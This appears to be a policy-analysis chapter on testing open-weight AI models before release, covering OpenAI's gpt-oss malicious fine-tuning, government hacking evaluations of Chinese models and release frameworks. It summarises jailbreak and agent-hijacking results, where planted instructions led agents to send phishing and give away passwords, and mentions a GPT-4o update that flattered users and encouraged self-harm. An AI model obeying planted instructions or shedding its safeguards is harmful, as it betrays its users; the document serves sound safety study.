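The AI Office's enforcement powers took effect on August 2, 2026, a year after the duties they enforce. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reported that the office's evaluation unit had 36 staff. The Commission said in *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* that it would still begin with technical discussions with developers and use its formal powers if these were not enough.

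Three weeks later, on August 24, the AI Office used one of these powers to send its first formal requests for information, with extra questions for developers of models with systemic risk, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Dozens of companies received requests, according to Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026). Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that the requests concerned cybersecurity, safety and copyright, and followed several security incidents at leading laboratories. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, did not name the recipients, so it is unclear whether Meta or Mistral was among them.

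Because Meta refused to sign, it has to persuade the AI Office that its own methods are adequate, whereas Mistral, as a signatory, can show that it has followed the code. Kroet reported in 2025 that companies outside the code would face more inspections, but the Commission has not announced any inspection or fine of Meta under these rules. *Article 101* allows fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide annual revenue, which would be almost $5 billion for Meta, based on its 2024 revenue of about $165 billion.

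Muse Spark Open, which Meta released in October 2026, could become the first serious test of Meta's approach. Training a model takes roughly six operations per weight in use for each token, or piece of a word, in the training text. With 42 billion weights in use at a time, Muse Spark Open would pass the threshold of 10^25 operations after about 40 trillion tokens, a plausible amount for a leading model. If it did pass the threshold and Meta offers it in the EU, Meta must give the AI Office an account of the model's risks, even though it has published the weights.

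Developers that signed the code have also faced scrutiny. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported in November that the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. Both companies had signed the code, and both keep their most capable models closed.

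## Testing before an irreversible release: OpenAI's gpt-oss in 2025

On August 5, 2025, three days after the EU's duties for general-purpose models began, OpenAI published the weights of two language models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b. They were the company's first open models since GPT-2 (Goldman, 2025, *OpenAI launches its first open model in years*). Before publishing them, OpenAI trained copies of the larger model to be as dangerous as it could make them and measured how dangerous they became. The release is therefore a good case for asking whether a developer can usefully test weights that it cannot recall once they are published.

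### Two sides of irreversibility

Few people dispute that a developer loses control of a model's weights once it publishes them. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) lists this among the risks of open models, and even NVIDIA's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, a July 2026 letter against banning open weights, concedes it. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two OpenAI models. In April 2025 outside evaluators found that an update to the closed model GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the previous version. It could not have done this with the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than 3 million times a month.

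Critics of untested releases reason from this fact as follows:

1. The developer of an open-weight model cannot withdraw or repair it after publication.
2. If the model has a dangerous ability, people who want to misuse it can therefore keep that ability for good.
3. Tests can find at least some dangerous abilities.
4. A finding can keep the ability from the public only if it comes before publication.
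5. Someone should therefore test the model first.

The third premise offers only partial protection. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) quotes David Krueger, a professor of machine learning, who told Canada's House of Commons that existing tests can show that a system is dangerous but not that it is safe. If he is right, a bad result may be enough to justify withholding a model, though passing the tests never quite justifies releasing one.

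The argument also doesn't show that the government should do the testing, since the "someone" could be the developer or a contractor. Those who want officials to test models, or want the law to require testing, as Anthropic did in 2026, need a further premise. They might argue that a company has too much to gain from a favorable result, or that officials know things about weapons that companies do not.

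Objectors start from the same fact and argue that a test would reveal little:

1. Testers examine the model that the developer plans to publish, with its safeguards in place.
2. Anyone who downloads the model can remove the safeguards, and people who mean harm will do so.
3. The testers have therefore examined a different model from the one that does the damage.

*US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) calls this argument common but unpersuasive. MacCarthy replies that closed models can also lose their safeguards, through further training or through distillation (training another model on their outputs). He argues that the chance that someone will remove a safeguard is no reason to leave it out. This is a fair defense of safeguards, but it does little to show that testing them is informative. It also leaves out the closed developer's ability to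 monitor customers' use and cut them off.

A better reply is that testers can examine a version with reduced safeguards or none, as CAISI often does, so the first premise need not be true. The objection does describe much past testing. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's paper on its gpt-oss tests, notes that recent open-weight developers had estimated harm by reporting how often a model refused unsafe requests.

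A different objection concerns what happens after a bad result:

1. The developer of a closed model can treat a bad finding as advice, because it can launch the model and still repair it later.
2. The developer of an open-weight model has no later chance, and any safeguards it adds beforehand may not last.
3. After a finding of serious danger, its only responsible choice is to keep the weights private.
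4. A test that is advisory in law therefore works as a veto.

The objectors are largely right about the most serious findings. MacCarthy, who wants the government to review open-weight models, strengthens their case by arguing that compulsory reviews would need a ban on models that fail them. If the findings are milder, the developer can instead retrain the model without the dangerous material, or offer it only as a service while defenders prepare.

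A mistaken veto is also easier to correct than a mistaken release. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) points out that a developer can release a closed model's weights later but can never take them back once they are public. Waiting does have a drawback, because better open models keep appearing and weights held back for six months may find few users. But if a model is dangerous, skipping the test to avoid a veto only keeps the developer from finding out.

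### The delay and the test

OpenAI postponed gpt-oss twice. The first delay, in June 2025, was unrelated to safety. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said something "unexpected and quite amazing" had come up, according to Tech.co's *OpenAI Delays Open-Weight AI Model for ‘Something Amazing’*. On July 11, a week before the planned launch, Altman announced a second delay for more safety tests and a review of "high-risk areas." He wrote that once weights are out, "they can’t be pulled back," Gizmodo reported. The Decoder's *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns* (2025) quotes his colleague Aidan Clark as writing, "This one can’t be deprecated," meaning that OpenAI could not retire the model as it retires its closed ones. OpenAI released the weights about three weeks later than planned.

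OpenAI's main test was worst-case fine-tuning, which its researchers call malicious fine-tuning. They imagined an attacker with technical skill, good training infrastructure, the ability to collect specialist data and a computing budget of at least $1 million. This attacker could train gpt-oss further but not build a comparable model from scratch. Wallace and colleagues then played the attacker, using OpenAI's own training systems. They produced one version of gpt-oss-120b that almost never refused a harmful request, another with extra training in biology and web research, and a third with extra training on hacking exercises. They published none of these versions and described the training only in outline.

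OpenAI wanted to know whether any version of gpt-oss reached the level it calls "High." In biology, a High model gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat, beyond what the novice could get elsewhere. OpenAI compared gpt-oss with o3, a closed model it had already placed below High. It also compared gpt-oss with three Chinese open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, to see whether gpt-oss would add much to what people could already download.

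### What OpenAI found

The biology version did well on written questions and badly on practical laboratory work. The table combines human experts' scores with results from the paper and OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025).

| Biology test | Human score for comparison | gpt-oss-120b after worst-case fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Long written answers about the stages of making a biological threat | About 20% | Above |
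| Multiple-choice questions on unwritten, hands-on knowledge | 63% for a strong expert, 80% for experts' consensus | Between the two |
| Troubleshooting virology experiments | 40% on average | Above |
| Finding mistakes in published laboratory protocols | 54% | Below |
| Finding mistakes in unpublished protocols | 36.4% | Below |

In OpenAI's own biology tests, the fine-tuned model scored one point higher than o3 on hands-on knowledge and lower on everything else. In separate tests run with SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, it scored about as well as o3 on average. The researchers used a nearly finished copy of gpt-oss. In the model card, which uses the released version, o3 is ahead on hands-on knowledge too.

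These results put gpt-oss below High, but perhaps not far below. In July 2025 OpenAI had begun treating another of its products, ChatGPT Agent, as High in biology. METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and reviewed OpenAI's methods, noted that o3 had already beaten the experts on three of four biology tests, all except the one on published protocols. Much of the case for calling o3 and gpt-oss safe enough therefore depended on whether that test's 108 questions measured laboratory skill well. One outside reviewer recommended dropping the test from the criteria because it covered real laboratory problems imperfectly. OpenAI kept it, saying it captured something the other tests missed.

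The fine-tuned gpt-oss usually outscored the other open-weight models, though seldom by much. It roughly matched Kimi K2 on hands-on knowledge. It slightly beat DeepSeek's model on published protocols and had a clear lead on unpublished ones. On the SecureBio tests, it scored 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek's model. The comparison probably exaggerates its lead, because OpenAI did not give the Chinese models worst-case training. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might add a small amount of biological risk without significantly advancing what open models could do.

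The marginal risk of gpt-oss fell while OpenAI was testing it, even though the model itself became no safer. OpenAI had first planned to compare gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek's model. Qwen3 Thinking and Kimi K2 came out partway through the work, and OpenAI cites them as confirmation that gpt-oss did not significantly advance the state of the art in biology. A developer that relies on marginal risk can therefore improve its result by waiting for a competitor to release a model first.

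The cybersecurity results were much less worrying. The researchers trained the model on 264 hacking puzzles from public competitions and then gave it professional-level puzzles that it had not seen. It improved slightly, by less than the margin of error, and finished about 3 percentage points behind o3. They estimated that it would need 367 attempts at each professional puzzle to solve 75% of them. That many tries may be practical for someone searching public code for flaws, but they would probably give away an intruder on a live network. On five simulated computer networks, no model completed a single attack without help. (OpenAI's two documents disagree about whether any model succeeded with hints.)

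Most of the failures came from general weaknesses that had little to do with hacking. The model misjudged how long commands would take, misused its tools and abandoned promising approaches too early. These failures were reassuring in August 2025, but developers of every kind of model were trying hard to fix such weaknesses.

### Who checked the work

OpenAI asked METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang to review its methods. They received an early draft of the paper, unpublished details of the training data and an hour to question the researchers. OpenAI says they made 22 recommendations and that it acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 that the reviewers considered most urgent. For example, it added training data on protocol mistakes so that the fine-tuned model would better imitate what an attacker could build. The company's internal Safety Advisory Group then concluded that gpt-oss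 had not reached High in biology or cybersecurity.

The review had limits. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve its public account. OpenAI would consider only suggestions it could carry out within 14 business days. It showed METR early results from a different model, o4-mini, and did not ask whether releasing gpt-oss was a good idea. METR made 17 of the 22 recommendations. OpenAI counted 9 of those 17 as adopted, while METR's table shows 8.

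METR's main complaint was that OpenAI had not published clear criteria for what counts as High. OpenAI answered that it had set thresholds for biology in advance, but it would not share them or the reasons for them. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how close gpt-oss or o3 came to the thresholds, though they can see that gpt-oss scored lower on most tests. A government tester with access to the thresholds could check this without making them public, which is one of the better arguments for government testing.

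OpenAI names no government body among its reviewers. It had signed a testing agreement with CAISI a year earlier, so it already had a way to arrange a government test, and CAISI might have tested the model without either side announcing it. As far as the public record shows, though, OpenAI tested gpt-oss itself and chose who would review the work.

### How far the example reaches

The gpt-oss release disproves the strong claim that nobody can meaningfully test open weights in advance. OpenAI tested the kind of model an attacker would have, and the last delay was about three weeks. It also brought in outsiders, and there is no sign that its trade secrets leaked.

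The gpt-oss case is much weaker evidence about small developers. OpenAI had its own training systems, unpublished biology data, a stronger model to compare with, and scientists with doctorates to write and answer new test questions. A university group has few of these things. The computing budget assumed for an attacker might alone exceed what such a group spends on its own model. In 2024, OpenAI itself asked NTIA to spare small developers this kind of assessment. A government laboratory that did the work at public expense could remove much of the cost, but developers would still have to wait for the testing to finish.

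A second company has since done something similar. Thinking Machines Lab, former OpenAI executive Mira Murati's start-up, released its first model, Inkling, on July 15, 2026, a little over a year after its founding (Ghaffary, 2026). Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* describes the company's own evaluations, early access for four outside organizations, and versions of the model that the company trained to comply with harmful requests. The outside testers covered general misuse, vulnerable users, weapons and hacking, and attempts by the model to escape human control. Neither they nor the company found a material increase in risk over existing open-weight models.

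Inkling shows that a young company can do this, but its developer is hardly a typical small one. The model has 975 billion weights, more than eight times as many as gpt-oss-120b. Its test also seems to have been less demanding. The company describes removing the model's tendency to refuse, but mentions no extra training in biology or hacking and reports no scores. In *Inkling*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) wrote that the model card was much shorter than he had come to expect from American laboratories. To its credit, the company held back the weights of a smaller version until it had finished testing that too.

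OpenAI's reassuring results also don't carry over to stronger models. In October 2026, researchers reported that Z.ai's open-weight model GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for six Firefox releases into working attacks before users received the fixes, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. Little more than a year earlier, gpt-oss could not break into any practice network on its own. Wallace and colleagues had expected such progress and warned that even small open models might eventually reach High capability. Because small increases in risk add up across releases, they wanted developers to consider a model's total risk as well as its marginal risk.

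The case also leaves the veto objection untested. Because the result was favorable, OpenAI never had to decide whether to cancel a model it had announced and twice postponed.

### Trying to build safeguards that last

Much of this dispute would disappear if developers could make safeguards permanent, because testers could examine the released model and trust that attackers would face the same one. Researchers have mainly tried to make safeguards last by training finished models to resist tampering and by keeping dangerous material out of the training data.

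Defenses against tampering have mostly failed so far. Their developers often report that the defenses withstand thousands of harmful training examples, but Casper and colleagues found that other teams usually defeated them with far less effort. Defenses that held up better tended to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency. Even a defense that survives thousands of steps of further training may delay an attacker by only minutes and cost them only tens of dollars. Casper and colleagues conclude that enough training can undo any safeguard, so the practical aim is to make undoing it expensive.

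Filtering the training data is more promising because a model cannot easily recover knowledge it never had. Several studies found that filtering greatly reduced what models knew about biological weapons, with little effect on unrelated abilities. The Chinese company Moonshot later removed hacking material from a model's training data. But filtering did not help much with gpt-oss. OpenAI removed hazardous material and roughly halved some of the biology data, yet gpt-oss performed about as well in biology as o4-mini, a closed model trained without that reduction. Casper and colleagues suspect that success depends on the details of the filtering, which developers rarely publish.

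Filtering is also limited because a model trained without material on a dangerous subject may still answer questions about it if the user supplies a textbook or lets it search the web. Testers therefore have to give a filtered model those tools, as OpenAI did with its biology version.

### Proposals of 2026

Few developers have followed OpenAI's example. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, a 2026 study by Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues for the research organization RAND, reviewed 37 families of open-weight models released between the start of 2025 and April 2026. Only one family met all four of the practices the study recommends, and most met none. This weakens the objection that government tests are unnecessary because developers already test their own models.

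Zhang wants developers to state, before testing, what kind of attacker they have in mind, including the attacker's technical skill, subject knowledge, organization, equipment, money and time. OpenAI had specified several of these, but its choices left gaps. METR pointed out that a biology company might retrain gpt-oss extensively for legitimate reasons and then publish the result, and that OpenAI had treated this case as out of scope. When weights are open, a single capable group can produce a more dangerous version, which everyone else can then download.

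Other proposals would change how models are released. In July 2025, Özcan and colleagues suggested that a model's openness should depend on how safe its developer can show it to be. Thinking Machines adopted a similar rule in 2026, to choose "the most open option the evidence supports." Under such a rule, a developer might first give a model to a few security specialists, then offer it as a monitored public service, and finally release the weights if nothing alarming turns up. Before releasing the weights, the developer can also let users train the model further on the developer's own servers, where it can see what they do and stop them. Releasing in stages weakens the veto objection, since a bad finding can hold a model at one stage without blocking it entirely. However, Thinking Machines admits that it has not worked out what evidence should allow a model to move to the next stage.

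Tse and colleagues offer the most detailed plan, which Z.ai developed with Concordia AI, a Chinese organization that works on AI safety, and published in November 2026. It sorts models into three zones:

- **Green:** the risk is broadly acceptable even after someone has removed the safeguards or trained the model for harm, and the developer can publish the weights.
- **Yellow:** the risk is tolerable only with further precautions, so the developer limits access or releases the model in stages.
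- **Red:** the model has crossed a line for unacceptable harm, such as serious help with biological weapons, and the developer suspends the release.

The developer places a model by considering where people will use it, who might misuse it, what it can do after worst-case modification, and how well society could cope with the harm. Tse and colleagues argue that an open-weight model should count as dangerous at a lower level of ability than a closed one, because more people can misuse it and nobody can supervise them. This contradicts developers who consider it unfair to hold open models to a stricter standard. One of the organizations making the argument itself publishes some of the strongest open weights in the world.

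The framework also calls for more scrutiny as a model approaches the best closed models, and an outside audit if it surpasses them. Models well below that level would need only a simple evaluation. This could spare most small developers the expense of a test like OpenAI's.

Tse and colleagues present GLM-5.3 as an example of staged release. Z.ai first gave the model to selected security partners, then opened access through its service, and published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations. The Firefox attacks reported in October came from the same model. Z.ai may have known the model was capable of such attacks and judged the risk acceptable, or its tests may have missed it. Under the framework, developers mostly apply the zones to their own models, so outsiders would need to see the test results to tell which happened.

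## Government tests of Chinese open-weight models: DeepSeek and Kimi K3

The American and British governments have tested open-weight models from several Chinese developers, including Z.ai, the developer of GLM-5.3. The results are relevant to the claim that reviewing American open-weight models is futile while people can download comparable Chinese ones.

This argument from marginal risk works only if the Chinese model is about as good at the harmful task as the American one. CAISI has been measuring this since 2025, mostly for hacking.

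### CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek

The Chinese company DeepSeek released its open-weight model R1 in January 2025, and by September downloads of its models had risen by nearly 1,000%. On September 30, CAISI published an evaluation of R1 and two later DeepSeek models, R1-0528 and V3.1. It compared them with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4 on 19 benchmarks. Some of the benchmarks were public, and others were private ones that CAISI had built with universities and federal agencies. *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025) reports that CAISI downloaded DeepSeek's weights and ran them itself, so it needed nothing from the company.

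The best American model beat V3.1, the best of the three DeepSeek models, on almost every benchmark. The gap was widest in software engineering and hacking, where the American model solved over 20% more tasks. But the strongest American models were closed, and the futility argument is about weights people can download. Two of the hacking tests allow a closer comparison. CVE-Bench tests whether a model can exploit known flaws in web applications, and Cybench consists of puzzles from hacking competitions. In December 2025 CAISI republished the scores alongside those of Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model that the Beijing company Moonshot had released on November 6.

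| Model | Weights | CVE-Bench | Cybench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Closed, American | 65.6% | 73.5% |
| Opus 4 | Closed, American | 66.7% | 46.9% |
| gpt-oss | Open, American | 42.2% | 49.5% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Open, Chinese | 50.5% | 40.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | Open, Chinese | 36.7% | 40.0% |

On these tests, gpt-oss was a better free hacking tool than any DeepSeek model, so the earlier release of DeepSeek's weights did not make a review of gpt-oss futile. Three months after gpt-oss appeared, Kimi K2 Thinking overtook it on one test but still trailed on the other, which strengthened the argument that such a review would be futile.

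CAISI also tested DeepSeek's safeguards. When testers used a common jailbreaking technique, a way of wording requests to avoid refusals, R1-0528 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Testers planted malicious instructions to divert software agents from their users' tasks, and agents built on R1-0528 were on average 12 times as likely to follow them as agents built on leading American models. In simulations, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails and gave away users' passwords.

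An attacker who downloads the weights can circumvent their safeguards anyway, as CAISI (2026) noted in its July assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2, so the jailbreaking result is of little use in judging what that attacker could do. The hijacking result matters more to businesses that build products on the model, because a planted instruction can work wherever the model runs.

### The charge of commercial rivalry

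The Commerce Department presented the DeepSeek evaluation as an American victory. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said it was clear that "American AI dominates" and called reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted." CAISI evaluated DeepSeek because Trump's AI Action Plan directed it to evaluate Chinese models. CAISI's mandate covers international competition as well as security, and according to NIST it also works to ensure American dominance of international standards.

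Hartford, in *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, called CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek a political hit piece and protectionism presented as security research. Hartford makes "uncensored" models, so he has a stake in how officials treat open weights. He pointed out that CAISI had reported no backdoors or spyware in DeepSeek's weights. People who run the model on their own computers send no data to China, unlike people who use DeepSeek's app. He also objected that outsiders cannot reproduce private benchmarks, and that CAISI had tested for Chinese political bias but not for American bias.

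Hartford is right that Lutnick's statement reads like trade promotion, and that a test for only one country's propaganda cannot show which models are more biased. Private benchmarks help prevent developers from training on the test questions, deliberately or by accident, but they require outsiders to trust CAISI. Hartford was wrong to say that CAISI left out other open models, since it included gpt-oss. He also overlooked that an agent running on someone's own computer can still obey a planted instruction to send a password to a stranger.

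CAISI's later work does not fit the charge well. In 2025 it found that one American model cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's V3.1 for similar performance, but in 2026 it reported that DeepSeek's V4 Pro was more cost-efficient than the most competitive American model on 5 of 7 benchmarks. An office that existed only to disparage Chinese models would probably have left out the 2026 result. The hacking scores are also harder to slant than most, because an attack either works or fails.

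### Kimi K3

Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026 and planned to publish the weights by July 27. The British and American institutes, UK AISI and CAISI, published their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on July 23, when K3 was available only as a hosted service. Moonshot released the weights after the assessment, according to TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* adds that the company published a technical report and some of its software at the same time.

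It is unclear whether Moonshot cooperated. The testers said the "specifics of Kimi K3's hosting setup" had limited them to a selection of hacking tests. That limit could have arisen if they used the service as ordinary customers, or if they had an arrangement with the company. No public report found so far shows that Moonshot gave them an early copy of the weights or a version without safeguards.

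The main test was ExploitBench, which researchers at Carnegie Mellon University built from 41 recent flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. A model receives a flaw and tries to turn it into a working attack, earning credit for each stage it reaches, from crashing the software to running arbitrary code on the target. K3 scored 32.2%, while the leading American models averaged 76.2% (Shen, 2026, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). GLM-5.2, previously the best open-weight model at hacking, scored 24.4%. K3 never reached the final stage, which the leading American models reached for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

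The testers also gave K3 a foothold in The Last Ones, a simulated company network with about 20 machines. The full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading American models. K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two most capable closed models had done so in six and seven of their ten attempts.

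UK AISI and CAISI noted that the simulated network had no active defenders, did not penalize a model for setting off alarms, and contained a route deliberately left open by its designers. They concluded that K3 could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself, if someone told it to and gave it initial access. Their estimate of its overall hacking ability relied on ExploitBench alone, so it was less certain than the estimates for other models. They also tested K3 with its safeguards on but the American models with theirs off, which probably made little difference because K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks.

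The assessment covered only hacking, and the testers do not report any worst-case fine-tuning. UK AISI wrote in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that it intended to test K3 more fully once the weights were released. Its tests of earlier open-weight models probably underestimated their abilities slightly, because it had made no special effort to bring out their best performance.

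Given these results, the strength of the futility objection depends on how the American model compares with K3. In July 2026, an American company that published weights as good at hacking as the leading closed models would have given attackers far more than K3 did, so reviewing its model would have been worthwhile even though K3 was about to be free. If the American model was no better than K3, the objection was much stronger, at least for hacking. The tests provide no evidence about biological or chemical weapons, for which the relevant comparison might be a different Chinese model, or there might be none.

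### How quickly the comparison changed

A stronger Chinese model followed within weeks. On August 14, Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 and said it would hold back the weights for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). One researcher told reporters Baptista and Chen that this seemed to be the first time a Chinese laboratory had publicly cited safety as its reason for delaying the release of open weights.

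CAISI's assessment, published on September 17, called GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for hacking. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic found in *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* that it could build complete attacks without human help, as Anthropic's Mythos had done in April. Simple techniques got past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of attempts but failed against Anthropic's own safeguarded models. Anthropic benefits from this comparison because it sells closed models that compete with GLM-5.3. But Japan's AI Safety Institute, which sells no competing model, reported on October 30 that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as capable as its predecessor at developing attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超* (2026).

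Each such release extends the futility objection to more American models. Supporters of the objection can reasonably say that whatever an American company withholds today will soon be available from China, since UK AISI estimated in July 2026 that leading open-weight models were only four to seven months behind the best closed models in hacking.

But even a few months' delay has some value. According to Fasano and colleagues, organizations with early access to Mythos found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software before attackers had a comparable model. Many software maintainers are slow to install repairs after a flaw is found. Still, if Anthropic had published Mythos's weights in April, attackers could have searched for the same flaws at the same time.

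### Moonshot removes hacking data from K3.1 Pro

In October 2026 Moonshot limited the hacking ability of its next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro. It removed hacking-related material from the training data and from the environments where the model learned by trial and error, while keeping general coding skills, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). The company said it aimed not to publish weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability."

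On Moonshot's own hacking test, K3.1 Pro scored 81.0%, while a similar version without these measures scored 90.5%. The failure rate therefore doubled, from 9.5% to 19%. K3.1 Pro still outperformed its predecessor, so Moonshot had slowed the growth of its models' hacking ability but not stopped it.

The test is internal to Moonshot, so outsiders cannot judge how hard the tasks are or how much ability those 9.5 points represent. They can run other hacking tests on K3.1 Pro now that its weights are public, but they cannot repeat the comparison because Moonshot has not published the unfiltered version. A government tester with the company's cooperation could have examined both versions.

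Moonshot's standard is also permissive. If the "absolute frontier" includes closed models, the company could publish weights almost as good at hacking as the best closed model. Attackers would then get nearly the same ability without anyone monitoring them or cutting off their accounts. Even so, Moonshot's decision weakens the version of the futility objection that assumes Chinese developers will publish whatever they can train. Moonshot gave up some performance and Z.ai accepted a short delay, though neither step kept a capable model off the internet for long.

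### What Chinese law requires

China has required some checks before release since August 2023, when its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services took effect. A company must carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with regulators before offering the public a service that could shape public opinion or mobilize people, which in practice includes general-purpose chatbots. The content rules mostly cover political and other prohibited speech, discrimination, privacy and intellectual property, so a model could satisfy them and still be very good at breaking into foreign computer networks.

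The measures apply to services for people in mainland China and do not mention the publication of weights. A company that runs a chatbot there clearly has to comply, but it is much less clear that uploading weights for others to download counts as offering a service. Moonshot and DeepSeek do both, so regulators can examine their chatbots, but that is different from reviewing what people abroad could do with a modified copy of the weights.

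China may be moving closer to such a review. AsiaOne reports that in October 2026 it proposed banning exports of AI technology for generating malware and restricting exports of AI tools for discovering vulnerabilities. The draft was open for public comment, and it is unclear whether a general-purpose model that is good at hacking would count as such a tool. If it did, uploading its weights to a website that foreigners can use might count as an export. The Chinese government would then be restricting the release of some of the models whose free availability is supposed to make American reviews pointless.

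### What export controls can do

The United States has already used export controls against closed models. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a license to export Mythos 5 and Fable 5 to any foreign person, even one inside the United States. According to Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Anthropic could not verify every user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models worldwide. If Anthropic had published the weights, a license requirement would have come too late for copies already downloaded.

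Khawam argues that export controls can still reduce the risks of open weights if governments apply them at the right points. For an American model, the natural point is before the developer uploads the weights. But American export rules have traditionally not covered published software and technology. In January 2025, the Biden administration issued a rule that would have controlled the weights of the most advanced closed models but exempted published ones. The Trump administration dropped it that May.

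The United States can restrict Chinese developers' access to the advanced chips they need for training. This may delay future models, but it doesn't affect weights already online. American export controls also can't stop Moonshot from publishing a model it has trained, or an American from downloading it. Preventing that would require some kind of ban on Chinese models, which is a separate dispute.

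### Testing without the developer's consent

Governments have usually tested Chinese models after developers released the weights. The table shows when CAISI published its findings on five of these models, using dates from its evaluations and from NIST.

| Model | Weights public | CAISI's findings published | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | January 2025 | September 30, 2025 | About eight months |
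| Kimi K2 Thinking | November 6, 2025 | December 12, 2025 | Five weeks |
| GLM-5.2 | June 16, 2026 | July 17, 2026 | One month |
| Kimi K3 | Due by July 27, 2026 | July 23, 2026 | Four days before the deadline |
| GLM-5.3 | Late August 2026 | September 17, 2026 | About three weeks |

A government that has a model's weights can learn a great deal about the model without the developer's help. It can measure the model's abilities, compare them with other models', remove the safeguards and carry out worst-case fine-tuning. It can also test abilities for which the developer has reported no results. Z.ai, for example, had reported no results on hacking benchmarks for GLM-5.2, and CAISI found the model about as capable at hacking as Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released four months earlier.

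Without the developer's cooperation, testers usually cannot see the training data, so they may not know whether it included the test questions. They also cannot examine unreleased versions of the model or ask the developer why it considered the risks acceptable.

Testers can sometimes publish results before a model's weights come out, even if the developer offers no special access, as happened with K3. This is possible only when the developer first sells the model as a service and the testers can use it. Testers don't have this chance when a company publishes the weights on the day it announces the model, as Z.ai did with GLM-5.2.

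A government that tests a model late has less time to warn software makers and network operators before attackers have it. It loses little else if the developer is Chinese, because neither Washington nor London could have ordered Moonshot to keep K3's weights private. If the developer is American, the government also loses the chance to persuade the company to retrain the model, release it in stages or withhold the weights. Under the futility objection, a government's weak influence over Chinese companies is a reason to give up its stronger influence over American ones. That makes sense only for an American model that adds little to what people can already do with models they can download, and the surest way to find out whether a model fits that description is to test it before release.

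## The open letter of July 2026 and Anthropic's reply

In July 2026 some American officials wanted to restrict the use of Chinese open-weight models in the United States. More than 200 technology companies eventually signed a public letter in response, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*. The letter argued against a ban and took no position on whether governments should test models before release. Anthropic did not sign. It opposed a ban too, but it wanted testing to be compulsory.

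### The plans to restrict Chinese models

Officials were reacting to Moonshot's launch of Kimi K3 on July 16, which brought open-weight models closer to the best American models. Four days later, Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) reported that parts of the administration were reviving plans that had failed in 2025. The Commerce Department had considered adding several Chinese laboratories to its Entity List, which would have cut Americans off from their models unless the government granted a license. The White House had considered letting American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for any breach. Officials who worried about stifling innovation blocked these plans, but some of the leading opponents had since left the White House.

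The government could also discourage the use of Chinese models without banning them. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, wrote that the government could create just enough regulatory risk to deter regulated businesses from using them, according to The Decoder. On July 21, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the administration would examine Chinese models for stolen American technology and might impose sanctions. The next day, Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House science office, accused Moonshot of using distillation to copy Anthropic's technology, according to Axios' *Nvidia CEO to Washington* (2026).

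None of these plans would have made anyone test an American model before release. They concerned the use and hosting of foreign models.

### What the signatories argued

*Nvidia, Microsoft lead call for open-weight AI models after Kimi* (Shepard, 2026) points out that the letter does not mention China or Moonshot. The signatories' first argument is economic. Open weights let a start-up or university build on an advanced model without training its own or paying a leading laboratory's prices for every task. This creates competition among model developers and among the companies that sell chips, cloud computing and applications.

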